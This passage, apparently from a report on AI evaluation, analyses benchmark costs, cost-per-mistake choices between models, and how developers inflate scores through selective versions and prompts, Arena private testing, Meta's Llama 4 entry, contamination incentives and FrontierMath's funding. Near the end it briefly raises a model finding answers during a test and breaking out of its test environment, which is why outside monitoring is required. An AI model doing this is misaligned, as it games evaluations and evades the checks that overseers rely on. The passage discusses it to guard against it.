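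Prices fell 31-fold a year among the models with the highest GPQA-Diamond scores, compared with 1.7-fold among those with the lowest. To separate the causes, the team looked at open-weight models, which face more price competition because anyone can run them, and then adjusted for falling hardware prices. They attribute a roughly 3-fold fall in price each year to more efficient models and software.

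The last column of the table comes from a second pair of regressions, one predicting scores from time alone and the other from time and price. On GPQA-Diamond, adding price reduced the estimated yearly gain from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale. Starting from 50%, a score would reach about 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second. About half of the measured progress was therefore associated with higher spending.

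The share was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that developers improved models' mathematics and coding through reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts and doesn't directly make it more expensive to use.

Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model rose 3- to 18-fold a year. This cost can rise while the price of a given score falls, because the two trends follow different models. Suppose this year's best model scores 70% on a benchmark and costs $100 to run. A year later, a new model scores 70% for $15, while the best one scores 85% and costs $500. The price of a 70% score has fallen almost sevenfold, and the cost of running the best model has risen fivefold. The rising cost matters more to an evaluator who has to test each new best model.

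The study can't show that higher spending caused the better scores. The more expensive models may also have had better training data or designs, and the prices include the providers' profit margins. The result also depends on the sample. For the seven models that set records on GPQA-Diamond, adding price to the regression left the yearly gain unchanged at 1.00. Contamination could also distort the price trend, because a cheap new model trained on the test answers can score above its real ability, which makes that level of ability look cheaper than it is.

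Experiments like McFadyen and colleagues', which give the same model different budgets, are better evidence of the effects of spending. But they can't show how prices change over the years, and Gundlach and colleagues' data are among the best available for that.

### Putting a price on mistakes

A frontier leaves the buyer with several reasonable choices. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, choose among them by putting a price on mistakes:

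> expected cost per task = price of the attempt + error rate × cost of a mistake

Suppose one model costs $0.10 a task and is right 80% of the time, and another costs $1.00 and is right 90% of the time.

| Cost of a mistake | Expected cost with the $0.10 model | Expected cost with the $1.00 model |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | $0.50 | $1.20 |
| $9 | $1.90 | $1.90 |
| $50 | $10.10 | $6.00 |

The more expensive model adds $0.90 to the price of each task and prevents one mistake in every ten tasks, so it is worth buying once a mistake costs more than $0.90 ÷ 0.10, or $9. By the same calculation, OpenAI Solo is worth choosing over the Gemini agent in the earlier table only if a failed task costs more than about $72.

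The formula can include waiting time and the cost of a model declining to answer. If the more expensive model takes two minutes longer and each minute of waiting costs $0.50, the break-even point rises from $9 to $19.

The break-even point is only as certain as the difference in accuracy. If the evaluator measured the 80% and 90% on separate samples of 100 tasks, the 95% interval for the 10-point difference runs from about 0.2 to 19.8 points, so the break-even point could be anywhere from about $4.50 to $450. Before paying for more tests, a buyer should roughly estimate what a mistake costs, because at $1 or $1,000 per mistake the choice would be clear without them.

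Dividing the price by the success rate, as in *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), is simpler but can give a different answer. In the example above, a correct answer costs about $0.13 from the cheap model and $1.11 from the expensive one, so the cheap model ranks higher no matter how much harm its mistakes do. This measure works best when a user can spot a wrong answer immediately and try again. Zellinger and Thomson object that trying again doesn't reliably help, because a model may keep failing the same question.

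Zellinger and Thomson tested six models on 500 of the hardest questions from the MATH benchmark. Reasoning models cost 10 to 100 times as much per question as the others but made far fewer mistakes. The break-even point, above which avoiding a mistake is worth the higher price, is $0.01 per mistake in the paper's abstract and $0.20 in its detailed results. Most mistakes at work cost far more than either figure, so Zellinger and Thomson recommend that buyers usually choose the most powerful model.

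That advice is convincing when an answer costs a few cents and the better model is much more accurate, but less so for agents that cost several dollars a task and differ by only a few points. Mistakes can also be hard to price. Zellinger and Thomson calculate the cost of a medical misdiagnosis at about $333, based on malpractice payouts. This leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so the true figure should be much higher.

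Some buyers try to save money with a cascade, which sends each question to a cheap model first and passes it to an expensive one if the cheap model's confidence is low. In these tests, using the expensive model alone was usually better once a mistake cost more than $0.10. A cascade that started with Llama 3.1 405B was an exception. It made more mistakes than a smaller Llama model but detected them more reliably, so it passed the right questions to the expensive model.

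### Choosing a rule for the comparison

Giving models or methods equal budgets is the best way to test a claim that one is better than another, because it rules out spending as the explanation. The evaluator still has to decide what to make equal. On HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier in three of eight benchmarks when the organizers counted tokens, but in only one when they counted dollars. Dollar comparisons also go out of date when prices change; o3's price, for example, was cut by 80%.

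Models rank differently again when compared by speed. On OSWorld2, one of the sets of computer tasks in *cua-speedrun*, every configuration on the speed frontier used GPT-6 Astra, while the cost frontier included Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 59.9% for $2.91 a task. It makes sense to compare models at equal amounts of whatever resource users are short of, and to publish token counts as well so that readers can recalculate costs when prices change.

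Comparing models at the same low token budget can also hide progress. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models usually did better at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks more reliably. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 points on average. The two oldest models leveled off early, while the later ones generally kept improving. The team used only 12 of the problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

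An evaluator looking for a dangerous ability should try to get each model's best performance on a budget that a determined attacker could afford. An attempt that uses 50 million tokens costs about $50 on GPT-6 Astra if nearly all of them come from the cache, which is little money for a criminal group. Telling the model whether each try succeeded is also realistic, because an attacker can see whether a break-in worked. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, the evaluator should report it as a minimum.

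Testing a product with unlimited attempts and feedback would overstate how well it performs for a customer who pays for one attempt and has no answer key. For a buying decision, the evaluator should test each model with the settings and budget that the customer will use, even if the models then use different numbers of tokens.

When readers have different budgets, a curve of score against spending is more useful than any single number, and it shows whether one model leads at low budgets and another at high ones. The evaluator doesn't need a separate run for every point. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a study of security agents, uses completed runs to work out which tasks the agent would still have solved with a smaller budget.

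In that study, the relationship between spending and performance differed by benchmark. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, success rose with spending. On a benchmark in which agents investigate attacks, extra spending didn't help much unless it led the agent to better evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score on that benchmark at a lower cost than some of its rivals.

A curve drawn from completed runs may underestimate what an agent can do on a small budget. An agent that knows from the start that it has only $1 to spend might skip some checks and submit its answer sooner. A few new runs at the low budget would show how much difference this makes.

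## Allowing for the interests of whoever reports the score

A developer that tests its own model usually sets the budget, writes the prompt, picks the scaffold and decides which rival models to include. It also gains customers and investors if the score is high. It can make each of these choices in its own model's favor without breaking a rule or publishing a false number.

| Choice | How it can flatter a model | Example |
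|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | Reporting only those on which the model leads | A model exactly as good as its rival should lead on about 10 of 20 benchmarks by luck, and a table of those 10 would show a clean sweep |
| Prompts and versions | Trying several and reporting the best | The best of ten equally good versions can score almost 3 points too high |
| Settings | Quoting the most favorable harness, effort level or token limit | On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another |
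| Rivals | Leaving out the strongest one, or testing it in a weaker scaffold | Claude Opus 4.5 scored 9.5 points less on SWE-bench Pro in a standard scaffold than in Claude Code |
| Results | Counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds | Kimi K3 averaged 73.8% on *E-Bench* but solved 87.6% of tasks at least once in three attempts |

A developer is gaming a benchmark if it picks a number because that number makes the model look better than it is. Scores can also be inflated without any intent to mislead, and this is probably more common. A team tries several versions of a model during development, keeps the one that scores highest and reports that score. This is a reasonable way to choose a model, but the reported score is too high because it partly reflects luck.

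### The best of ten equal versions

Suppose a developer has ten versions of a model that are all equally good and would solve 80% of tasks in the long run. It tests each version on its own sample of 500 tasks, so each score has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The expected top score is:

> expected best score = true score + d × standard error

Here d is the average value of the largest of several random draws from a normal distribution, in standard deviations. For ten versions it is 1.54, so the best score should be about 2.8 points too high, and the developer would report 82.8% although no version is better than 80%. The excess is 1.0 point with two versions and 4.0 points with 50, so the first few versions make the most difference.

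The effect is smaller if all ten versions face the same 500 tasks, as they usually do. An easy set of tasks raises all ten scores together, so, as in any paired comparison, only the tasks on which the versions get different results matter. If any two versions differ on 10% of the tasks, the standard error to use in the formula is:

> √(0.10 ÷ (2 × 500)) = 0.01, or 1 point

The best score should then be about 1.5 points too high.

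Real versions also differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. If the versions' true abilities vary by as much as the standard error, the best of ten, each tested on a separate sample, should score about 3.9 points above the average version. About half of that lead would remain on a second test.

As with prompt tuning, the developer can remove the luck from the score by retesting the winner on tasks set aside at the start and reporting only that result. This adds only one run to the ten already done.

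### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The biggest public argument about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, which its operator, LMArena, now calls Arena. Users vote between two anonymous answers, and the site converts their votes into scores. On the usual scale of this kind, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analyzed records of 2 million votes covering 243 models. They found that developers could test many unreleased versions under anonymous labels and publish only the score they preferred. They counted 27 such versions from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025, just before Meta released Llama 4. They found none from academic labs.

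How much this helps is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated it and report two inconsistent gains, about 100 points from 10 versions and about 50 points from 20. By the formula above, the first implies a standard deviation of about 65 points in the versions' scores, and the second about 27. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the researchers chose this spread arbitrarily. It puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and argues that even this disappears as new users vote.

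LMArena's figure is about right as an estimate of the effect of luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a score has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the highest-scoring of 50 equally good versions should score about 14 points too high, or a little less if some votes are ties.

Singh and colleagues also tried it on the real site, entering two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do, so the copies were tied. But a developer that can choose to publish only the higher score benefits from this noise. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, and some of that gap may reflect a real difference between the versions.

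LMArena sees nothing wrong with helping developers find the best version of their model. That is reasonable if Arena's voters want the same things as the model's customers. But a version that wins because voters like its style may be no better at anything else, and new votes won't correct that if the new voters like the style too.

Private testing also gives the developer data on what users ask. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a test built to resemble the site, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. It gained little on other tasks. LMArena points out that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed prompts and uses a model as judge, so the gain on the site itself could be quite different.

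Both sides have a stake. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they disclose this. LMArena is defending its own product. It says its testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to any developer, including Cohere, for which it tested nine unreleased models in early 2025.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the policy as of April 2026, still lets developers test several versions privately and be the only ones to see the results. If a developer releases a tested model, Arena marks its score as preliminary until enough new votes come in, which deals with luck in the private tests. Singh and colleagues had also asked for a published limit on private versions, such as three at a time, and for the release of every score, but the policy includes neither.

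### Meta's Llama 4 entry

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a score of 1417 on the leaderboard for an "experimental chat version" of the Maverick model. This was not the version people could download. According to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*, the rules didn't specifically forbid customized versions, and the entry's name included the word "Experimental". But readers weren't told that the score didn't apply to the public model.

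LMArena responded within days. In a statement quoted by the blogger Willison (2025), it said that Meta should have made clear that the model was customized to appeal to human voters. It published more than 2,000 of the votes and changed its policy. It now requires developers who put a model on the site early to confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release publicly. According to AINews, the downloadable Maverick did worse than several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when LMArena tested it.

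Meta told reporters that it experiments with many versions, as no doubt every developer does. Tuning a version for chat is ordinary development, but using that version's score to launch a different model is misleading, whether or not the rules allowed it. The Decoder reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. He was in a position to know, but he was also founding a rival company and had other complaints about Meta.

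### Favorable prompts and private benchmarks

Choosing a prompt can have much the same effect as choosing a version. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, studied this in embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that programs can search it or compare meanings. The standard benchmark reports one score per task and lets developers supply their own prompt. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen ran six models on 11 datasets, with about 40 sensible prompts per dataset.

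Most of the models' published scores were above the median across these prompts. A model could gain places by using its best prompt while the others kept their defaults, and one rose from fifth to third. When one model was given its best prompt and its rivals their worst, any of the six could come first. No developer controls its rivals' prompts on the public leaderboard, so that result is only an upper limit on the effect of prompt choice.

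Kostiuk and Enevoldsen call this "prompt hacking" but stress that it need not be intentional. Part of the pattern may have an even more innocent explanation. If developers train a model with a particular style of prompt, it should do better with that style than with one a stranger makes up. A customer who follows the instructions would then get the published score. Some models also had defaults that made them look worse than they were, which is hard to reconcile with careful cherry-picking. All six models are small, so the size of the effect may be different for large chat models.

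Selection is harder to detect if the benchmark is private. Ganhotra gives three examples from 2026. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 with a score of 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)", against 68.5% for GPT-5.4, and gave no results for other companies' models. On an internal coding evaluation, Anthropic compared Claude Opus 4.7 only with its predecessor. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, led its announcement of Composer 2.5 with scores on its own CursorBench.

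OpenAI didn't describe the tasks in Expert-SWE, so readers can't tell how much the 4.6-point gain means. If the two models got different results on 10% of the tasks, the gain would be 3.3 standard errors with 500 tasks but only 1.5 with 100. An internal benchmark can be a good guide for the developer, who knows what is in it and can keep it out of the training data. For everyone else, it is weak evidence that the new model is better than the old one and no evidence of how either compares with rival models.

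### A game in which every developer contaminates

Developers also decide how hard to try to keep test questions out of their training data. *GAPERON* (Godey, Antoun and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of French and English models built at Inria, a French research institute. The team left the questions in because they expected readers to compare their models with others whose developers had not carefully removed such questions, and they described this incentive as a game.

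Each developer picks a contamination level c between 0 and 1. Its payoff is:

> payoff = m(c − c̄) − αc − βp(c) − γ

- m is the value of a lead on benchmarks, and c̄ is the other developers' average contamination.
- α is the cost of contamination to the model's general quality.
- β is the penalty for getting caught, and p(c) is the chance of it, which rises from 0 to 1 as c does.
- γ is a fixed cost, which applies only if c is above 0.

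Users don't make any choices in this game, but their preferences affect m, which is larger if they care more about benchmark scores, and α, which is larger if they care more about how well the model writes.

A developer can't change c̄, so its best choice doesn't depend on what the others do. If m is no larger than α, nobody contaminates. If m is larger, contamination pays up to the level c*, where the extra benefit equals the extra risk:

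> β × p′(c*) = m − α

Here p′ is the rate at which the chance of getting caught rises. Every developer chooses c* if the net gain, (m − α)c* − βp(c*), covers the fixed cost γ.

Suppose m = 3, α = 1, β = 4, γ = 0.1 and p(c) = c². Then c* is 0.25, and the net gain of 0.25 exceeds the fixed cost. But every developer does the same, so nobody gets a lead and each ends up with a payoff of −0.6. If they had all stayed clean, each would have had 0, though any one of them could then have gained 0.15 by cheating alone. Doubling the penalty halves the contamination level, and tripling it stops contamination because the net gain no longer exceeds the fixed cost.

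The result depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that m is larger than α, which Godey and colleagues consider realistic, though they measure neither. The second is that the chance of getting caught rises slowly at first and faster later. If even mild contamination were easy to spot, and more of it added little to the risk, a developer would do best either to stay clean or to contaminate as much as possible. Godey and colleagues also assume that all developers are identical and that scores rise linearly with contamination.

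Nobody has fitted the game to data, though the team's experiments are relevant to parts of it. The team deliberately trained one set of models on benchmark test questions. The models' scores became competitive, and the quality of their writing fell moderately. Even when test questions made up as much as 75% of the training mix, these models only modestly outperformed other open models, so the benefit does seem to level off. The experiments did not measure the penalty or the chance of getting caught.

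Godey and colleagues also found that contamination can rise without anyone choosing it. Developers use automatic filters to pick good text from the web, and some filters give high scores to text that looks like an exam. The team hid 35 benchmark questions among almost 100,000 web documents and ranked them all with four filters. The filter behind OLMo 2, an open model, put every hidden question from MMLU and GSM8K in the top 5%. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of documents, such a leaked question becomes about 20 times as common in the training data.

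The team found exact matches for 24% of MMLU's questions in OLMo 2's training data, compared with 1% for OLMo 1. Some matches are false alarms, such as "Which of the following statements is true?", but the increase is large. A developer might cause such an increase while only trying to collect better text, and it has little reason to look for the cause if its scores are going up.

### OpenAI and FrontierMath

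Evaluators have interests too, especially if a developer pays them. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of very difficult math problems. It then came out that OpenAI had funded the benchmark (Fortune, 2025). In a LessWrong post titled *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor for Epoch AI complained that contributors had not known about the funding. Most had believed that the questions and answers would stay fully private.

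*Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* is Epoch AI's account of OpenAI's role in the benchmark. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them and had access to the solutions, except for those in a held-out set that was still in preparation. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024 but didn't get permission until shortly before the o3 announcement. Even then, it didn't explain who had access to the problems. Epoch AI also admitted that it could have told contributors earlier that an AI company was paying for the work.

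OpenAI's position is known mainly through Epoch AI. Tamay Besiroglu, an associate director there, said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems. In a longer extract in Search Engine Journal, Besiroglu also said that OpenAI fully supported the held-out set. Fortune asked OpenAI whether it had used its access despite the verbal agreement, but reported that OpenAI had not yet answered. According to The Decoder, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the o3 score was accurate but said Epoch AI couldn't vouch for it before running its own test on held-out problems.

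Branford and Kraft (2026) overstate the case in *The Benchmark Trap* when they write that such behavior "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". Nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems, and Epoch AI remained free to test any company's model and publish the results. But OpenAI had access that its rivals lacked, and readers didn't know. It could also have gained from the problems without training on them. The LessWrong post reports, second-hand, that OpenAI used them for validation. This usually means comparing versions of a model during development, which would be selection of the kind described above.

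Epoch AI has since promised to tell contributors and the public about funding and data access from the outset. It now states on its benchmark page that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. For 50 held-out problems, OpenAI gets the questions but not the solutions.

The held-out set is a useful check but not a sensitive one. If a model solves about a quarter of the problems, the gap between its scores on the 50 held-out problems and the other 250 has a standard error of 6.7 points. The gap would have to exceed about 13 points before Epoch AI could rule out chance. OpenAI also has the 50 questions, so it could pay mathematicians to solve them.

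### Companies that sell training data and rank models

Scale AI sells training data to some of the developers whose models it ranks. Bansal and Maini (2025), in *Peeking Behind Closed Doors*, worry that such a company has a reason to design tests that suit its customers. Even with good intentions, the company may use the same experts to write training answers and to judge models. Those experts may then rate a model trained on their answers more highly than other judges would.

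Bansal and Maini simulated this second problem with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet standing in for two companies' experts. Each model answered 10,000 instructions, and the researchers trained a copy of the same small model on each set of answers. GPT-4o and Claude then judged the two copies on 805 new requests. Claude preferred the copy trained on Claude's answers 61% of the time, while GPT-4o preferred it 49% of the time. The 12-point difference is far too large to be due to chance, and it changed which copy came first.

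Language models are known to favor their own writing, so the simulation can't show that human experts would do the same. Bansal and Maini say they see no such effect in Scale AI's actual rankings. Maini also works at DatologyAI, a company that prepares training data, so one of the critics has an interest in the same market. Their proposals are still sensible. They want evaluators to publish their financial ties to developers, and companies to keep their data and evaluation teams apart, as financial firms must do with some of their divisions.

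### Whether money and reputation are a good enough defense

Epoch AI says that it approached several funders before OpenAI and that a benchmark like FrontierMath takes substantial resources. This is easy to believe. If each problem took an expert 11 hours, as the tasks in *GIM* did, 300 problems would cost $330,000 at $100 an hour, and FrontierMath's problems are probably harder to write. Without OpenAI's money, the benchmark might have been much smaller or come much later. Developers also control access to unreleased models, so an evaluator that refused all dealings with them could test only released ones.

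A result can be correct even if whoever reports it has an interest in it. OpenAI stood to gain from its audit of SWE-Bench Pro, but independent checks largely supported the audit's findings.

The argument from reputation is that a developer or evaluator caught misleading people loses more than it gained. In the game above, this loss is the penalty β, which is a deterrent only if the chance of getting caught is high enough. Meta got caught quickly, probably because anyone could download Maverick and compare it with the version on the leaderboard. With a closed model, outsiders would have had much less evidence. OpenAI's role in FrontierMath became public with the o3 announcement, but its access to the solutions came out only after someone inside the project complained. Reputation therefore offers little protection against selective reporting on an internal benchmark, where outsiders have nothing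 to compare.

In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organization RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that governments and charities fund continuous testing outside the companies that build the strongest models. They list RAND among the organizations already doing some of this work, so they have an interest too, but the recommendation addresses the right problem. Until that funding arrives, developers could pay for a benchmark without owning it. If OpenAI had funded FrontierMath on the condition that no developer saw the solutions, Epoch AI would have had the same budget and could have vouched for the score on the day it was announced.

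## Writing and reading an evaluation report

Readers can allow for an evaluator's interests only if they know who ran the test and how, and few published scores include that information. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, as of June 2026, and checked which details were missing. The results came from 30 organizations, through public leaderboards, logs from common harnesses and direct contributions. The collection leans toward English-language benchmarks and the strongest models, so its percentages don't describe all published scores.

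For 96.5% of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For question-and-answer benchmarks, these settings are the temperature and the maximum number of output tokens. For agents, the record must also include the harness and the evaluation's plan and limits, but no agent result included the plan and limits.

A missing setting doesn't prove that the evaluators kept it secret, because a setting that appears only in a paper's appendix counts as missing if nobody copied it into the record. An evaluation may also be impossible to repeat even if its record includes both basic settings, because the record can lack the prompt or the hardware. The comparison between developers and outsiders is more informative. Across 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both had reported, the outsiders' records contained 16.6% of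 the basic settings on average, and the developers' records contained none.

The median benchmark had 3 of the 28 recommended documentation fields (10.7%), mostly because the separate program that automatically writes benchmark descriptions hadn't yet covered most benchmarks. Much of the documentation comes from these descriptions, and only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had one. Among the benchmarks reported for GPT-5, those with a description had 93% of the recommended documentation, and the rest had 11%.

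Of the 49,865 pairs of model and benchmark, 98.2% had scores from only one party, which leaves about 900 pairs on which readers could look for disagreement. Reuel and colleagues report two very different rates of disagreement, which they define as scores that differ by more than 5% of the metric's range, or five points on a percentage scale. They found it in 7.2% of those pairs and in 94 of 181 groups (51.9%), where a group is a set of scores from several organizations for the same model, benchmark and metric. They call the two counts equivalent, but the denominators differ. Most of the 900 pairs seem to have had no shared metric to compare.

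The 51.9% is also uncertain for other reasons. The five-point threshold does not account for chance, and on a benchmark with 45 tasks, different results on three tasks would exceed it. The software that matches benchmark names was right for only 77.4% of a sample, so some of the "disagreements" may be between different tests. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, Llama 3.2 has a score of 20.9% from one organization and 61.8% from another, but it comes in several sizes, so they may not have tested the same model. Large gaps were much rarer on MMLU-Pro as a whole, where 166 models had results from at least two organizations and only six entries exceeded the threshold.

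### What the 41-document audit can support

Angulo and colleagues' coders read the documents themselves, which avoids losing details in copying. Of the 41 documents, 38 qualified: 12 system cards (developers' reports on new models), 19 benchmark papers and 7 third-party reports. The coders looked only at the first capability score in each. To count as stating the elicitation budget, a document had to identify the harness and give at least two further details, such as the token limit or the number of attempts.

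Five of the 38 documents (13%) met that standard, and another 30 mentioned some part of the budget. Four of the five were benchmark papers and one was a third-party report. None were system cards, although Angulo and colleagues had predicted that system cards would do better than benchmark papers. A system card may cover dozens of evaluations, which leaves little room for the details of each.

The two coders agreed on the code for the elicitation budget in only 48% of the documents in the main comparison. In 11 documents, one coder accepted the description of the harness and the other didn't, and one of the study's authors coded all 11 as partial. Counting them as full statements would have raised the share of documents that fully state the budget from 13% to 42%. The 13% therefore depends on a strict reading, but even on a lenient one, most documents don't fully state the budget.

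The finding that no document addressed all five types of contamination is more reliable. Neither coder found a full statement about one of the five, exposure to a task's source material, in any document they both assessed. The rate for answers found during the test is the least reliable. It is 5% in the published results but could be anywhere from 0% to 45%, depending on which coder was right.

### What the proposals would add

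*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard file format for recording each evaluation run. The file records who ran the evaluation, which model they tested and through which service, the settings, and the scores with their metrics. Evaluators can also attach the model's answer to every task. Few fields are compulsory, so people can add old results with incomplete details. Conflicting results stay side by side. For example, LLaMA 65B has MMLU scores of 63.7 and 48.8 because two evaluators used different harnesses.

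Evaluation Cards, the system behind the study above, takes its results from that collection. It flags missing settings, thin documentation, scores reported by only one source, and conflicting scores, but it gives no grades. Researchers see the technical fields, while policymakers see sentences such as "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." It doesn't yet have a separate field for contamination checks, which is a serious gap.

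The similarly named EvalCards (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) are for people choosing a model. Developers would publish a short card with every release and display it wherever people can get the model. The card lists the languages and kinds of input tested, the ability each benchmark is supposed to measure, the metric, and separate safety results. Every benchmark should have a score from a prompt without solved examples, so that models are easier to compare. The sample card for the open model OLMo 2 lacks that score for six of its ten benchmarks, because the developers hadn't published one. The format is easy to read, but it has no field for the cost, the number of attempts or the margin of error.

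STREAM is much more demanding. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, by McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), sets a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. According to Angulo and colleagues, it covers prompts, tools, scaffolds, limits on resources, the number of runs and confidence intervals, but not contamination. A report gets one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three developers' reports that predate it. They didn't measure whether different graders would give the same marks, which matters given the disagreements in the 41-document audit.

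Angulo and colleagues' own form has four fields, designed to travel with a score:

- results for separate groups of tasks
- the elicitation budget
- the status of each of the five types of contamination
- whether anyone can generate new tasks of the same kind

For each type of contamination, the evaluator enters "controlled", "not controlled", "unknown" or "not applicable". An evaluator who enters "unknown" should give the reason, so the reader knows whom to ask. The reason may be that nobody outside the developer could check, that nobody did check, or that the evaluator knows but can't say.

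Ganhotra's rule of "no leaderboard without an audit trail" deals with faults in the benchmark itself. The trail would show how people reviewed the tasks, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the builders did about leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, the leaderboard would show a second score for that part. A second score would help with SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI didn't publish its label for each task, so nobody can recalculate the top score on the tasks it considers sound.

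A score can also go out of date. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Evaluation Scores Are Perishable Knowledge Claims*, want every score labelled with its type of evidence, its scope and an expiry date. Ratings by crowd workers might stay valid for weeks, and results from a controlled study with human judges for months. Once a score expires, readers would treat it as uncertain rather than disproved.

Expiry dates are a good idea, but fixed periods seem too crude. ARC-AGI-3 scores jumped between July and September, so a July claim about the best available model was badly wrong by September, but GPT-5.6's July score was still correct for that model. A report would be more useful if it named the events that should prompt a new test, such as a model update or an audit that finds broken tasks.

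Gilda and Gilda also cap how much readers should trust each kind of evidence, for example at 0.70 for marks from a model judge. They base this partly on a finding that models often misreport their own reasoning. That finding is weak evidence of how well a model marks someone else's answers, so the cap is hard to justify. Gilda and Gilda admit that they haven't tested their proposals on a large scale.

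### Official guidance

Official guidance on reporting is mostly voluntary and still developing. NIST published its draft on automated benchmarks, AI 800-2, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. The draft covers three stages of an evaluation: setting the objective and choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analyzing and reporting the results. In *NIST benchmark reliability*, researchers at Princeton argue that the final version should treat reliability as a separate objective because accuracy alone isn't enough.

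NIST's companion document, AI 800-3, covers margins of error. It uses data from 22 models to show that a more elaborate statistical model often estimates them more precisely than current methods do. NIST (2026) also took comments from August to October on TEVV-Athlon, a broader testing framework.

NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies, recommends keeping some tasks out of prompt tuning. Its guide does not cover how to interpret results, so it will give little help to a buyer who wants to know what a score means. For the special problems of testing agents, the guide refers readers to NIST's draft and other documents.

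Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the EU's AI Act and a California law require developers to disclose safety risks, but mainly for models trained with very large amounts of computing (thresholds of 10²⁵ operations in the EU and 10²⁶ in California). Most benchmark scores in advertisements for smaller models probably fall outside these rules.

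### Turning "82%" into a full statement

Suppose an independent evaluator has tested a model on a coding benchmark and wants to publish "82% on benchmark X". The table shows what a full report could include. The details are invented. "Nearly free" means that the evaluator already has the information or can calculate it in minutes.

| Item | What the report says | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Model M, version of 3 November 2026, high reasoning effort | Nearly free |
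| Benchmark | Version 1.2, all 500 tasks | Nearly free |
| Harness and scaffold | Names, version numbers and full prompt; command line but no web access | Nearly free |
| Budget | 2 million tokens per attempt; 11 attempts reached the limit and failed | Nearly free |
| Attempts | One per task; 410 tasks solved | Nearly free |
| Selection | Best of four prompts, chosen on 50 separate practice tasks; no other full runs | Nearly free |
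| 95% interval | 78.6% to 85.4%, treating tasks as independent | Nearly free |
| Results by project | From 71% to 91% across eight software projects, with the number of tasks in each | Nearly free |
| Cost | $890 in total, or $1.78 per task, with token counts and prices | Nearly free |
| Known faulty tasks | 30, of which the model passed 12; 84.7% on the other 470 | Nearly free if someone has published a list; otherwise about $35 for an AI check, plus human review |
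| Contamination | One entry for each of the five types | Nearly free for "unknown"; new runs for some checks |
| Reliability | Not measured | New runs: about $1,250 for seven more attempts at 100 tasks |
| Funding and access | The developer supplied free tokens and saw the results two days early, but couldn't block publication | Nearly free |
| Date | Run on 12 November 2026; test again if the model or benchmark changes | Nearly free |

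The cost is based on an assumed average of 100,000 new input tokens per attempt at $8 per million, 900,000 cached input tokens at $0.20 per million and 20,000 output tokens at $40 per million. Publishing the token counts lets readers recalculate the cost when prices change.

Some entries affect how to interpret the 82% score. If all 11 attempts that ran out of tokens had succeeded with a larger budget, the score would have been 84.2%, so the token limit can't have lowered it by much. Removing the 30 faulty tasks raises the score, because the model failed 18 of them. The 12 it passed are worth checking, since a model can pass a broken test by recalling a memorized solution.

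For contamination, the evaluator in this example might make these entries:

- **The tasks themselves:** unknown, because only the developer can search the training data.
- **Source material:** not controlled, because the tasks come from public software projects.
- **Later outcomes:** not controlled, because programmers published the fixes before the model's training ended.
- **General pattern:** unknown, because nobody ran altered tasks.
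- **Answers found during the test:** unknown. The evaluator blocked the web, cleaned the projects' history and read 50 transcripts, but nothing outside the test environment was watching for a breakout.

Under Angulo and colleagues' rule, the evaluator can write "controlled" only with that outside monitoring, so the last entry is required even though it may seem harsh. The rule is easy to miss, since even the sample form in their own paper is marked "controlled" without any monitoring, and their checking software flags it.

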